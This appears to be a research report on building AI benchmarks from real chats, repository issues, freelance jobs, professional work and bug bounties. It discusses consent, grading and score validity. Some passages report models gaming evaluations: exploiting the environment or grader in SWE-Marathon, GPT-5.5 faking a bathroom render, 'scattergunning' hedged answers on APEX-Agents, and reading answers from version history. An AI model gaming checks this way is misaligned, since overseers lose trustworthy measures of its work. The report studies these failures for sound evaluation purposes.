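Opt-in consent also changes the mix of requests. Among 1,000 WildChat conversations that Zhao and colleagues classified, 61.9% asked for help with writing or similar assistance and only 6.7% involved coding. Researchers disagree about how consent affects sensitive requests. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, suggest that people who agree to share their chats may withhold them. *Trust No Bot* (2024) suggests the opposite, that free access may have encouraged people to use WildChat for sensitive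 or forbidden tasks. Zhao and colleagues' automated filters flagged 10.46% of user messages as toxic, which fits the second view better, but settling the question would require a comparison with private traffic from the same period.

### Who sees the raw data, and what to publish

Running a test discloses the material to others. *SWE-WhatIf* told participants that only the research team and the AI companies that ran the replays would receive their data. A builder who tests models from five companies on confidential code may have to send the code to all five, and possibly to a sixth whose model grades the results. If the code's owner won't allow this, the builder can test only models that run on approved hardware.

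Publication then comes down to four main options.

| Option | Example | What outsiders can check | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public data with opt-in consent | WildChat, SWE-chat | The data, and any tasks and grades built from it | Nobody can recall the copies, and models may train on them |
| Private set run by its owner | Meta's Harvest | The written method | Outsiders have to trust the tasks and grades |
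| Aggregate results only | OpenAI's replays | Whether the reported figures are consistent | A biased sample or faulty grader can stay hidden |
| Method without data | A replay procedure that others run on their own logs | Whether the method works elsewhere | The original scores remain unverified |

People can consent to publication and still misunderstand the risk. Li asked Anthropic to take the interviews down, at least temporarily, and to seek fresh consent. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of raw transcripts and had been advised not to share identifying details if they wanted anonymity. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Li points out that the interviewer had assured participants in the general workforce group that their words would not be personally attributed to them. A permission form therefore needs to say plainly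 that readers may identify contributors even after the builder removes their names.

Deleting sessions protects contributors better than redacting them, but it makes results harder to check. *SWE-WhatIf* deleted each session once the replays were ready, along with the simulated user and starting state built from it. The researchers kept the replays and short summaries, so they could still analyse the results but couldn't run a newer model on the same task.

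A builder with private data can reduce this problem by repeating the work on public data. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* repeated its analysis on WildChat, a public dataset, because its main source, Microsoft's Bing Copilot logs, could not be released. Readers can check the WildChat results and see whether they agree with the Copilot results. The most a builder can responsibly publish about a private test is usually the method, the aggregate results and a repetition on public data.

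### The dispute over access

Sheahan and Carroll, writing on OpenAI's research blog, acknowledge that the most informative evidence about leading models is often available only to the companies that built them. They say companies usually can't share users' conversations because they are private. Competitors can't exchange them either, so it is hard to compare different companies' models on realistic requests.

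There is a strong case for restricting publication. Users who left a setting on did not agree to let strangers read their chats, and Li's experiment shows that a stranger could identify some of them with little effort. A release also can't be undone, and the tools for identifying people keep improving.

These arguments are much weaker against supervised access, in which an outside evaluator would work on the developer's systems, draw a sample, apply an independent grader and leave with only aggregate figures. This would let someone other than the developer check whether the sample was fair and the grading sound. Without it, the developer chooses the conversations, grades its own model and reports the result, and even an honest team can miss its own mistakes. The evaluator would have to choose the sample, because a check on conversations the developer picked would prove little. Some objections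 remain, since each additional reader is a further disclosure and existing terms may not permit it. Developers could address this by asking users for permission that covers named outside evaluators.

Sheahan and Carroll would instead have developers compare open, consented datasets with their private traffic and report how well they match. They tested WildChat this way and found it a loose but useful guide for ordinary chat and a much weaker one for work with tools. Such reports would help outsiders without exposing private conversations, but only the developer can make the comparison, so outsiders would still have to trust its account of how well the data match.

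Outside evaluators can also collect sessions directly from users, without needing an AI company to share its logs. Some coding agents store sessions on the user's own computer, and *SWE-WhatIf* recruited people who had such records, paying them £11 each. The study analysed sessions from only 16 people, all from a paid research panel in Britain and the United States, so the approach would need far more contributors to represent a product's users.

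## Turning repository issues into tasks

Test builders can avoid most of these negotiations by using public software projects. Anyone can read the bug report, the repair and the tests, and the project's licence already sets the terms of reuse. The project also keeps a dated history of its code as a series of saved changes, called *commits*, and anyone can restore the code as it stood at an earlier commit. Developers propose a change by opening a *pull request*, which the maintainers review and merge if they approve. Jimenez and colleagues built SWE-bench from this history, and SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro later adjusted their procedure.

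### From a bug report to a task

Astropy, a Python library for astronomers, used to crash on QDP data files with lowercase commands. It accepted only capitals, as in "READ SERR 1 2", although the QDP format allows either case and people often write the files by hand. A user reported the problem and included the error message and a two-line file that caused the crash. A developer fixed it in pull request 14365, which became a SWE-bench task.

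To find such repairs, Jimenez and colleagues collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept a pull request if the maintainers had merged it, if its text linked it to an issue (for example, "fixes #24") and if it changed a test file. A developer who edits the tests has probably added a check for the repair. This left 11,407 candidates, which they converted in four steps:

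1. They restored the code to the commit that the developer had started from, which still contained the bug. Old code needs old versions of other software, so they also built an environment by hand for each release of each project.
2. They took the request from the issue's title and description, plus any comments from before the developer's first commit. Later comments might have given away the solution.
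3. They split the pull request in two. The changes to test files became the hidden tests, and everything else became the reference solution. For Astropy, the reference changes only two lines. One makes the program ignore case when it works out what kind of line it is reading, and the other makes it accept "no" as well as "NO" for a missing value.
4. They added the hidden tests to the old code and ran them, then applied the reference solution and ran them again.

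Tests that fail on the first run and pass on the second are the fail-to-pass tests. Those that pass both times are *pass-to-pass tests*, which check that a repair hasn't broken something that already worked. The Astropy task has one fail-to-pass test and eight pass-to-pass tests.

Jimenez and colleagues dropped any candidate that would not install or had no fail-to-pass test. They also tried to drop tasks whose tests called a function the developer had created for the repair, because nobody could guess its name from the issue. This left 2,294 tasks, about 2.5% of the pull requests they started with. The web framework Django supplied 850 of them.

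To score a model, the evaluator restores the old code, adds the hidden tests and applies the model's *patch*, a file that lists the lines to add and remove. The model gets credit only if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes. A test that doesn't run counts as a failure.

Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, failed the Astropy task. It changed the capital letters in the pattern that recognises commands to lower case, so the pattern matched lower-case commands but no longer matched upper-case ones. The patch failed the new test and some of the existing ones. In one experiment, 110 of Claude 2's patches passed every test, and another 26 passed all the fail-to-pass tests but broke something else. Without the pass-to-pass tests, the model's score would have been almost a quarter higher.

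In that experiment, Claude 2 received the files that needed editing. When a search tool chose the files instead, it solved 1.96% of the tasks, the best result in the original paper. The models had to write a patch in one reply, without running any code. Later agents could explore a project and run its tests, which raised scores substantially. By August 2024, GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of 300 tasks, ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the harness.

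The Astropy task may also be flawed. The user complained only about commands, but the developer also changed the handling of missing values. If the hidden test contains a lower-case "no", a model that does exactly what the issue asks will fail.

### What the human screening removed

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a task that this kind of mismatch makes nearly impossible. A user of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, noticed that one function ignored its "copy" setting and asked whether they were missing something. The developers decided to retire the setting. The hidden test checks for a warning with the exact wording they chose in the pull request, but the model sees only the user's question.

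OpenAI was using SWE-bench to judge whether its models could work autonomously at a dangerous level, so a test that underestimated them was a safety problem. With the help of SWE-bench's creators, it hired 93 developers to review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on two possible faults: an issue description with too little detail, and fail-to-pass tests that would reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded a task if any reviewer rated either fault 2 or higher, or reported another major problem.

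The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague issues and 61.1% for unfair tests. Many tasks had both faults, and OpenAI removed 68.3% in total, which left about 540. From these, it kept as many as possible of the tasks that would take a developer more than an hour, then chose the rest at random to reach 500. One reviewer's objection was enough to remove a task, so OpenAI acknowledges that it probably discarded some good ones.

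GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original set to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Part of the rise may come from an easier mix of tasks, since 22% of the original tasks would take more than an hour, compared with 9% of the verified ones. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as we would expect if the reviewers had removed impossible tasks.

The screening for SWE-bench Verified made the test fairer but less like ordinary maintenance. It kept the issues that someone can resolve without asking for clarification. Developers had also resolved all the discarded issues, including the vague ones, often with information from discussions that the model isn't given.

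The screening also missed some faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) audits tasks that models often failed, including one from the code checker pylint. That task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions. Both the original filter for invented names and the human reviewers should have caught this. Moving the tasks to other machines can also cause problems. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the research organisation runs only the 484 tasks it has validated on its own infrastructure.

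### How SWE-Bench Pro changed the recipe

OpenAI discarded unclear issues. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) added the missing information instead. The benchmark, built at the data company Scale AI, has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects in several programming languages. No project supplies more than about 100 tasks, so a model can't score well just by knowing one project.

The changes are also longer. In SWE-bench Verified, 161 of the 500 reference solutions alter only one or two lines. Deng and colleagues excluded changes of up to about ten lines, and their average reference solution alters 107 lines across four files. The Astropy repair would be far too small to include. The benchmark is therefore a better test of substantial work, but a poor guide to how an agent handles the small repairs developers also need.

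A longer change involves more decisions that a hidden test may depend on. Slinko and colleagues classify more than half of the public tasks as new features, which need new names for their functions and files. Deng and colleagues therefore give the model up to three pieces of text.

People rewrite whatever description the developers left into a problem statement. They start from pairs of successive commits, so they don't need a well-written issue. In one case the original commit message was "enable vCard v4.0 contact import (close #1328)", with no further description. The rewritten version describes which files fail to import, whom this affects, how to reproduce the fault and what should happen instead.

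The second piece is a list of requirements drawn from the reference solution and the tests. The third, included where needed, describes the functions and classes that the tests depend on. In one task, the model must add Google Books as a source of information for Open Library, an online catalogue of books. The requirements include putting a function called `stage_from_google_books` in a particular file and logging a warning if a search returns more than one book. The third piece lists the inputs and outputs of this and several other functions.

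With this much detail, a model can no longer fail because it chose a different name, but the request now reads more like a technical specification than a bug report. Deng and colleagues say that the requirements describe behaviour without prescribing how to achieve it. But the Open Library list also names the files to change and an existing function that the new code must use.

When Deng and colleagues removed the requirements and function descriptions, GPT-5's success rate fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. They attribute the fall to tests that reject valid solutions. That is probably part of the reason, but the removed text also settles some design decisions that the model would otherwise have to make, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Engineers could help separate them by judging the patches that failed without the extra text. If many of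 those patches were good, the tests would account for most of the fall.

The last change concerns where the code comes from. Deng and colleagues divide the benchmark into three sets:

| Set | Tasks | Source | What it adds | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Anyone can run and inspect the tasks | Models may train on them |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | A check on whether developers have tuned their models to the public tasks | The tasks are private, but the code is not |
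| Commercial | 276 | 18 private codebases bought from start-ups | Business code that models are unlikely to have seen | Outsiders see only the scores |

The open-source projects all have *copyleft* licences, which generally require people who distribute modified versions to share the source code on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expect this legal requirement to discourage AI companies from training on the code, but it doesn't stop anyone from copying it.

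Models did worse on the commercial set, where Claude Opus 4.1 solved 17.8% of the tasks and GPT-5 solved 15.7%. The public scores of 22.7% and 25.9% come from runs with a $2 spending limit. Without that limit, GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks, so the size of the gap depends heavily on which runs we compare. Even under identical limits, a gap could arise because the commercial code is harder or because the models saw some of the public code in training.

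### Why an issue differs from a request to an agent

People who file issues are often writing to strangers who may decide to do nothing, so they may need to persuade them. A coding agent doesn't need persuading, but the Open Library task still keeps the headings of the project's issue template, including one for why the team should work on the issue and what measurable impact that would have.

An issue also tends to start a discussion. The scikit-learn user didn't ask for a warning message, or even for a change. The developers decided what to do after the user filed the issue, and the benchmark then tested models on that decision.

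A developer who types a request to an agent has usually already decided what they want. They have the project open, and they can correct the agent in their next message. This is why real requests contain much less detail than benchmark problems, as Kim and colleagues found. Someone working on Astropy might type only "make the qdp reader case insensitive". The kinds of work differ too. In Jha and colleagues' Harvest benchmark, refactoring and new features are the most common, and bug fixes make up a smaller share.

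A high score on an issue-based benchmark therefore shows that an agent can carry out a written specification in an unfamiliar codebase. Deng and colleagues say explicitly that they test this ability and not the ability to resolve ambiguity. The score is weak evidence that the agent can work out what a hurried developer means or recognise when it should ask. It also does not establish whether the project's maintainers would accept a patch that passes the tests.

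### Where these benchmarks stand

SWE-bench Verified is no longer a good way to compare the strongest models. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. That month, OpenAI stopped reporting results because of faulty tests and because models could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but in July it found serious faults in about 30% of the public Pro tasks (NeuronFeed, *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*).

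Developers still use SWE-bench Pro. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), an August report on a model for scientific work, includes it among its tests. The model's developers first had to modify the official test environment so that agents couldn't find the answer in the project's version history. They also used SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 tasks in nine programming languages. The SWE-bench website also lists SWE-bench Multimodal, whose 480 issues include visual material. Other projects, such as SWE-rebench, automate the collection of new issues.

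Several newer benchmarks do not base each task on a single issue. *SWE-Marathon* (June 2026) has 20 much longer tasks. An average attempt uses 27.2 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and leading agents solved fewer than 30% of the tasks. In 13.8% of attempts, the agent tried to exploit the environment or the grader instead of doing the work as intended. With only 20 tasks, each is worth five percentage points, so small differences between agents mean little.

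Slinko and colleagues cite other successors that focus on the user. Dialogue SWE-bench and SWE-together, both from June 2026, test agents in conversations with users. In SWE-Touch, from August, users edit the code themselves. Slinko and colleagues point out that results with a simulated user depend partly on how that user behaves and vary more from run to run than results with fixed messages.

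## Turning freelance jobs and professional work products into tasks

A logo, floor plan or sales forecast, unlike a bug fix, rarely comes with tests, so someone has to judge whether a model's version is good enough. Four well-known benchmarks handle this differently. SWE-Lancer and Remote Labor Index start from freelance jobs, GDPval from documents professionals produce, and APEX-Agents from business projects that experts acted out for the benchmark.

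### SWE-Lancer

Freelance programming jobs are the easiest to turn into tasks, because a script can check whether software works. Miserendino, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing the SWE-Lancer benchmark*, collected more than 1,400 software jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork. Payouts totaled $1 million and ranged from $50 for a bug fix to $32,000 for a new feature.

In the engineering tasks, the model writes the code and end-to-end tests check it. Experienced software engineers verified the tests three times. The tests operate the whole application, roughly as a user would, instead of calling individual functions. They therefore depend less on the names a programmer chooses, a dependence that has made many issue-based tasks unfair. They can still miss faults in parts of the application they don't run.

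In the manager tasks, the model picks one of several competing proposals and gets credit if its choice matches that of the engineering manager originally hired to decide. This makes grading simple, but the manager's choice wasn't necessarily the best one. Guessing also helps more here than in the programming tasks. A model choosing at random among four proposals would be right a quarter of the time, so readers should look at the two kinds of task separately.

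When OpenAI released SWE-Lancer in February 2025, the leading models could not solve most of its tasks. In July 2025 the company revised the tasks so that they no longer need an internet connection. Reliance on a connection had been a major cause of varying results, so scores from before and after the revision are not strictly comparable.

### Remote Labor Index

To cover freelance work beyond programming, Mazeika and colleagues posted a job ad on Upwork for each of 43 categories, such as 3D animation and presentation design. They hired 358 freelancers, who sold them 550 past projects for an average of $41 each. They also asked people who had published suitable work online for permission to use it. After several rounds of review, they had 240 projects in 23 categories, totaling over 6,000 hours of human work.

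In one project, a client supplies a few pictures of earbuds and wants five short animations that show off their features. Mazeika and colleagues blurred clients' faces and replaced company names and logos with invented ones. They arranged every brief under the same three headings but kept the client's wording where they could.

The index excludes work that requires a team, conversations with the client or a long wait for results. It also excludes content writing and related categories, because AI systems could already do many of those jobs and including them would add little information. Leaving out these jobs makes the index more useful for tracking progress, but its score therefore understates how much freelance work AI can do.

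Three evaluators compare each attempt with the human deliverable and decide by majority vote whether the attempt is as good and would satisfy a reasonable client. If the human deliverable has minor flaws, evaluators forgive similar flaws in the AI's version.

Evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but almost every attempt failed, and two people who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. The follow-up checks are more informative. Mazeika and colleagues re-examined every pass, and two of them regraded attempts at 50 randomly chosen projects without finding a wrongful rejection. With a sample that small, the rate of wrongful rejections could still be as high as 5.8%, more than twice the best score at launch.

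In October 2025, that score was 2.5%, or six projects, achieved by a commercial agent called Manus. Evaluators described 45.6% of all AI deliverables as poor in quality, 35.7% as incomplete (one video lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes) and 17.6% as corrupted or in an unusable format.

By mid-2026 the best score had risen to 15.8%, according to *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an update from the Center for AI Safety, one of the two organisations behind the index. Claude Fable 5 achieved that score, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. The models had improved, but they were also tested with more time, tools and money. In the original tests, a session on the developers' own computer-use harness ended after one hour by default, and the average deliverable cost $2.34 to generate. In the new tests, an agent had up to 24 hours, more than 30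 professional applications and a second agent that criticised its drafts. The spending limit was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. The update doesn't include an older model tested under the new conditions, so it can't show how much of the rise came from each change.

The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order but passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as the human evaluators did. One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how a judge could go wrong. The task was to produce realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 built a misshapen 3D model and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture, which a judge would notice only by opening the 3D file.

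### GDPval

Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, they chose the occupations with the highest total pay among those whose tasks are at least 60% digital. This gave them 44 occupations, including lawyers and nurses, and they collected 30 tasks for each, or 1,320 in total.

Practitioners with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. At least three people reviewed each task, partly to check that someone else in the occupation could complete it with the information provided. Private individuals' names are fictitious. The tasks exclude work that depends on proprietary software, personal data, unwritten knowledge or conversations with colleagues.

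Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* that GDPval's requests alone cost more than $500,000 to produce, and its 44 occupations make up less than 5% of those in the US government's catalogue. Their own benchmark covers the whole catalogue, but a language model wrote most of its requests, and they acknowledge that GDPval's data is of higher quality.

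For the 220 public tasks, experts from the relevant occupation read the request and ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Each model attempted each task three times and three experts graded each attempt, giving nine comparisons per task for each model. The experts could sometimes guess which deliverable came from an AI, because Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

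Claude Opus 4.1 had the best result at launch, when experts rated its work as better than or as good as the human's in 47.6% of comparisons. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties), according to Brand and Burnham (2026), *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI.

Because expert grading is slow, Patwardhan and colleagues also trained an experimental automated grader based on GPT-5. To compare it with the experts, they counted a preference for the model's work as 1, a preference for the human's as 0 and a tie as 0.5. If $H$ is the expert's verdict and $A$ the automated grader's, their agreement on one deliverable is

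$$1 - |H - A|$$

Average agreement was 66% between the automated grader and an expert, and 71% between two experts. Choosing winners at random would score 50% on this measure, so the automated grader is about three quarters of the way from chance to the agreement between experts. It agreed less with experts about capable OpenAI models, possibly because models tend to score their own output more highly, and it could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks.

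### APEX-Agents

The AI company Mercor, which recruits professionals to create tests and training data, avoided client confidentiality problems by inventing the clients. For *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), it assembled teams of bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers and gave each team a fictional project based on members' past work. The teams acted out their projects for five to ten days, with one expert playing the customer. In one scenario, consultants plan a wellness company's expansion into new countries.

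The emails, spreadsheets and slide decks the experts produced became the agent's workspace. The 33 workspaces average 166 files each, many of them irrelevant to any given task. The agent also gets applications such as mail, chat and a calendar, but can't search the web. Strictly speaking, these tasks weren't taken from real work, so their realism depends on how well the experts reproduced their jobs.

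The experts then wrote 480 tasks, split evenly among the three professions. They could test drafts on leading AI agents and revise them until the agents struggled. Brand and Burnham say it is unclear how far this moved the tasks away from ordinary work. In one short example, the agent has to calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio from the share price in one file and the earnings in another. In 422 of the 480 tasks, the agent only has to reply with a message.

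Each task has a rubric with one to ten true-or-false criteria, about four on average, and the agent must meet all of them. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, checks each criterion separately. It agreed with human experts on 98.5% of 747 test cases, far higher than the agreement on GDPval, probably because it checks specific facts rather than overall quality. Experts who hadn't worked on the tasks attempted 96 of them from scratch, which exposed minor faults in 10%.

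At launch in January 2026, Gemini 3 Flash was also the best agent, with 24.0%. It met 39.5% of the criteria on the average task, so it often did part of the work correctly and still failed. Mercor later reported 49.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

In July 2026, Mercor discovered that some models had raised their scores by giving several answers to a task. The grader checked only whether the right answer appeared, so a model doing a banking task could offer two valuations and pass if either was correct. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, call this "scattergunning". They kept and revised 80 tasks per profession, made sure each had a single correct answer, and added a new grader that rejects hedged answers.

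Claude Fable 5.1 led the revised version in September with 68.6%. Mercor's *APEX newsletter* now lists Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4%, apparently on the same version, since Fable 5.1's score there is unchanged. The tasks, grader and instructions all changed, so the rise from 24.0% to 82.4% does not reflect progress alone. Scores also depend on who runs the test. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) used its own harness and each model's default reasoning effort, and warns against comparing its results directly with Mercor's.

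### What a payout measures

SWE-Lancer and Remote Labor Index both convert success into dollars. A payout shows that somebody wanted the work and what they agreed to pay for it, which is better evidence of value than a test author's guess. It doesn't show how much the client gained, which could be far more than the price if a $50 repair keeps an online shop open on its busiest weekend, or nothing if a $5,000 website attracts no visitors.

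A job's payout also doesn't reliably show how hard the job is for AI. In Remote Labor Index, prices correlate closely with the hours people worked, but they also depend on where the freelancer lives, how urgent the job was and how many other freelancers wanted it.

Some of the prices are estimates rather than actual payments. Mazeika and colleagues used the prices professionals reported, which were either what they had earned or a fair price for redoing the work from scratch, and did not adjust them for inflation. GDPval has no payments, so Patwardhan and colleagues multiplied the estimated hours by the occupation's median wage, which gave an average of $398 per public task. Using the median wage probably undervalues the work of people as experienced as those who wrote the tasks.

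A total in dollars can also depend on a few large jobs. The most expensive project in Remote Labor Index cost $22,500, as much as 112 projects at the median price of $200. At launch, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 each completed 2.1% of projects, but their "earnings" were $1,280 and $858. Manus completed 2.5% of projects but earned $1,720, or 1.2% of the money available. A builder who reports dollars should also report the number of completed tasks.

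Finally, a payout leaves out the cost of checking the AI's work. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated how much this matters. A professional needed an average of 404 minutes for a public GDPval task, and GPT-5 was about 90 times faster. But an expert needed 109 minutes to review the result, and GPT-5 won only 39% of comparisons. Suppose that the expert does the whole job again whenever the model loses. The expected time is then

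$$4.5 + 109 + 0.61 \times 404 \approx 360 \text{ minutes}$$

where 4.5 minutes is the model's own working time. The expert finishes only 1.12 times as fast as without AI. With GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of comparisons, the expert would have been quicker working alone. The calculation is harsh in one respect, since people can often repair a draft instead of starting over. But it also ignores the cost of a serious mistake that the reviewer misses.

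### Why did models score 48% on one test and 2.5% on another?

In autumn 2025, the best model matched or beat experts in almost half of GDPval's comparisons, while the best agent completed one in forty Remote Labor Index projects. Several works, including *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026), note this contrast. GPT-5 scored 39% on GDPval and 1.7% on Remote Labor Index, so the gap can't be explained by different systems leading the two tests.

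| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human time per task | Median 5 hours (public tasks) | Median 11.5 hours | Mean 1.8 hours, as experts estimated |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | Video, 3D models, designs, audio | A short written answer |
| Information supplied | What the task needs | What the task needs | What the task needs, among many other files |
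| Standard for success | An expert prefers the AI's work or calls a tie | As good as the paid work and acceptable to a client | Every criterion met |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% | 24.0% |

Task length looks like the obvious explanation. Remote Labor Index projects took people more than twice as long as GDPval tasks, and within GDPval, models did best on tasks of under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. The true difference in length may be even greater, because the separate expert estimates that *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) uses for the public GDPval tasks have a median of only 2.34 hours.

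However, newer results from Remote Labor Index count against this explanation. Once models had completed enough projects for a comparison, the Center for AI Safety found that their success rate did not fall as human working time rose. If length were the main obstacle, models should do much better on the short projects. APEX-Agents also counts against it, since its tasks are the shortest of the three and models still failed most of them at launch. Length may have mattered more in 2025, when a one-hour limit could interrupt a big project, but there were too few successes then to tell.

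The amount of detail in the brief probably explains little of the gap, although it does affect results. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut their prompts to 42% of the original length, leaving out hints such as where to find the data. But Remote Labor Index briefs also contain everything a worker needs, because the people who had done the jobs supplied the briefs. Some leave more to the worker's taste, but Manus successfully completed one of these, a request for two "fun" Halloween advertisements.

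GDPval and Remote Labor Index have more similar standards for success than their scores suggest. Both compare the AI's work with a professional's and count a tie as a success. GDPval may be the stricter of the two in close cases, because an expert can prefer the human's version when the AI's is perfectly usable. When other experts reviewed the comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they rated only about 29% of its deliverables bad or catastrophic and thought about 23% were better than the human's. The most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". On Remote Labor Index, many deliverables were incomplete or would not open, so they would have failed even with a slightly lower pass mark.

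The remaining explanation, the kind of work, is the best supported. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, according to Brand and Burnham, while Remote Labor Index consists mostly of visual and audio work. On Remote Labor Index, agents succeeded mainly at jobs that suited their existing skills, such as sound effects, logos, reports and interactive charts. They struggled with architecture and games, where a worker has to inspect the result on screen, notice what is wrong and fix it. Remote Labor Index also left out writing jobs, which widened the gap further.

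Poor tools were also part of the problem. Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't run on the Linux desktop that some agents used, so those agents had to use free alternatives. Other agents relied on a separate video generator and inherited its faults, such as garbled text. Brand and Burnham suspect that the first results understated what the models could do. The developers told them they had since added software and extended the time limit, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4% with those improvements, so better tools alone would not have closed the gap for the models of the time.

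A builder could test this explanation by running the same agents, with the same tools and graders, on the writing jobs that Mazeika and colleagues excluded and on the video and design tasks in GDPval. If the kind of work explains the difference in scores, the agents should score close to GDPval's average on the writing jobs and close to Remote Labor Index's average on the video and design tasks. Until someone does this, neither percentage is a good estimate of how much of the economy's work AI can do.

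### Are the tasks too self-contained?

Brand and Burnham argue that even a perfect score on GDPval, Remote Labor Index or APEX-Agents would not show that AI can take over a whole job. In all three, an agent receives one request, works alone and hands in a result. An employee also has to find out what the client really wants, respond to feedback and keep the company's policies in mind. Removing confidential details may simplify the material further. Brand and Burnham still expect agents with higher scores to be more useful. They compare the likely effect to that of coding agents on programming, where people spend less time producing the work and more time planning, delegating and checking it.

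The benchmarks' developers had already conceded much of this. Patwardhan and colleagues list the one-shot format among GDPval's limitations and say they are working on more interactive versions. Mazeika and colleagues warn that an AI with a perfect score might still do worse than people at the kinds of work they excluded. They also say that GDPval shows how much AI could assist workers, while Remote Labor Index shows whether it can complete entire projects. This distinction has some merit, since many freelancers do receive a brief and return a finished file, and Brand and Burnham agree that tidy instructions are more realistic in freelance work than in an office.

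The Center for AI Safety goes too far, though, when it says that the rising score "directly captures" how quickly remote work is being automated. The index contains no projects that depend on talking to a client, which may be the last part of remote work that AI takes over.

APEX-Agents 1.1 offers some evidence on how much missing context matters. Bennett and colleagues put some of the necessary details, such as the firm's preferred accounting convention, in the workspace's emails and documents, and told the models to look there. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol searched the communications in only about 15% of runs, but performed considerably better in those runs. A model can therefore fail a task it has the skill to do because it doesn't look for the instructions.

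The best scores suggest that models are getting better at this too. But in these workspaces the agent can always find the missing detail, and it always leads to one correct answer. In an office, the only person who knows may be on holiday, or two managers may want different things. To test for that, a builder could withhold a necessary detail and let the agent question a person or a simulated colleague, but the results would then vary with the answers the agent gets.

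## Turning bug bounties into tasks

A bug bounty can provide both a price for a task and a way to check attempts at it, because software can often test whether a security flaw can still be exploited. Freelance jobs also come with a price, but rarely with a way to check someone else's attempt.

Security evaluators have often used capture-the-flag puzzles. The puzzle's author hides secret text, the flag, on a computer, and the agent has to break in and find it. A captured flag shows that the agent got in, but not which flaw it used, and the puzzle may be much simpler than the software that companies run. A bug bounty supplies a real system, a flaw that the system's owner has confirmed, a price for that flaw and often a fix.

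*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) draws its tasks from 40 publicly reported bounties in 25 open-source systems. One of these systems is Lunary, an AI developer platform that has paying customers. A missing permission check let Lunary users delete projects belonging to other organisations.

### Building the snapshots

A snapshot is the system as it stood after a particular commit. Later commits may repair one flaw and introduce another, so the history of one system can supply several tasks. Zhang and colleagues prepared each one by hand:

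1. They installed the software, started its servers and filled its databases. Lunary needed a web application, a database and accounts for two users.
2. They reproduced the flaw from the outsider's report and wrote an *exploit*, a script that demonstrates it. This was slow, because reports often leave out steps.
3. They tested the official repair, or wrote one if the bounty came without it.
4. They wrote *invariants*, which are checks that the system still works. Some test the code and others test the running servers and databases. They ran each check several times and fixed or removed the unreliable ones.

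Adding a system or task took up to tens of hours. This work produced a flawed copy of the system and a repaired one, and the grader relies on the difference between them.

### Three tasks from each bounty

| Task | What the agent receives | What it submits | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | The code, the running system and any logins | A script that demonstrates a flaw | The script works on the flawed copy and fails on at least one repaired copy, or it breaks a server or database check |
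| Exploit | The same, plus the bounty report and a script that checks for success | A script that demonstrates the reported flaw | The check passes on the flawed copy and fails on the repaired one |
| Patch | The code, the running system, any logins and details of the flaw | Changed code | The invariants still pass and the builders' exploit no longer works |

Detect is the hardest to grade, because the agent may find any flaw in the system. Suppose that $s$ is the flawed snapshot and $s_1, \dots, s_n$ are copies that each have one known flaw repaired. If $E$ is 1 when the agent's script works and 0 when it fails, the main check is

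$$E(s) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad E(s_i) = 0 \text{ for at least one } i$$

In the Lunary task, a script that deletes another user's project stops working once the permission check is added. The grader can therefore check which flaw the agent used as well as whether the script worked.

This method can miss a real flaw that the builders don't know about. It could also accept an unreliable script that happens to fail on a repaired copy, because the script reports whether it worked. Zhang and colleagues also reviewed the runs by hand. In Patch, the grader tries only one exploit, so a repair that leaves another way in could pass.

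### What agents earned in 2025

An agent that succeeds at Detect earns the award for reporting the flaw, and one that succeeds at Patch earns the award for repairing it. Exploit has no award of its own. The dollar score is the sum of the awards earned. Awards for reporting ranged from $40 to $30,485, and awards for repairs from $10 to $7,621.

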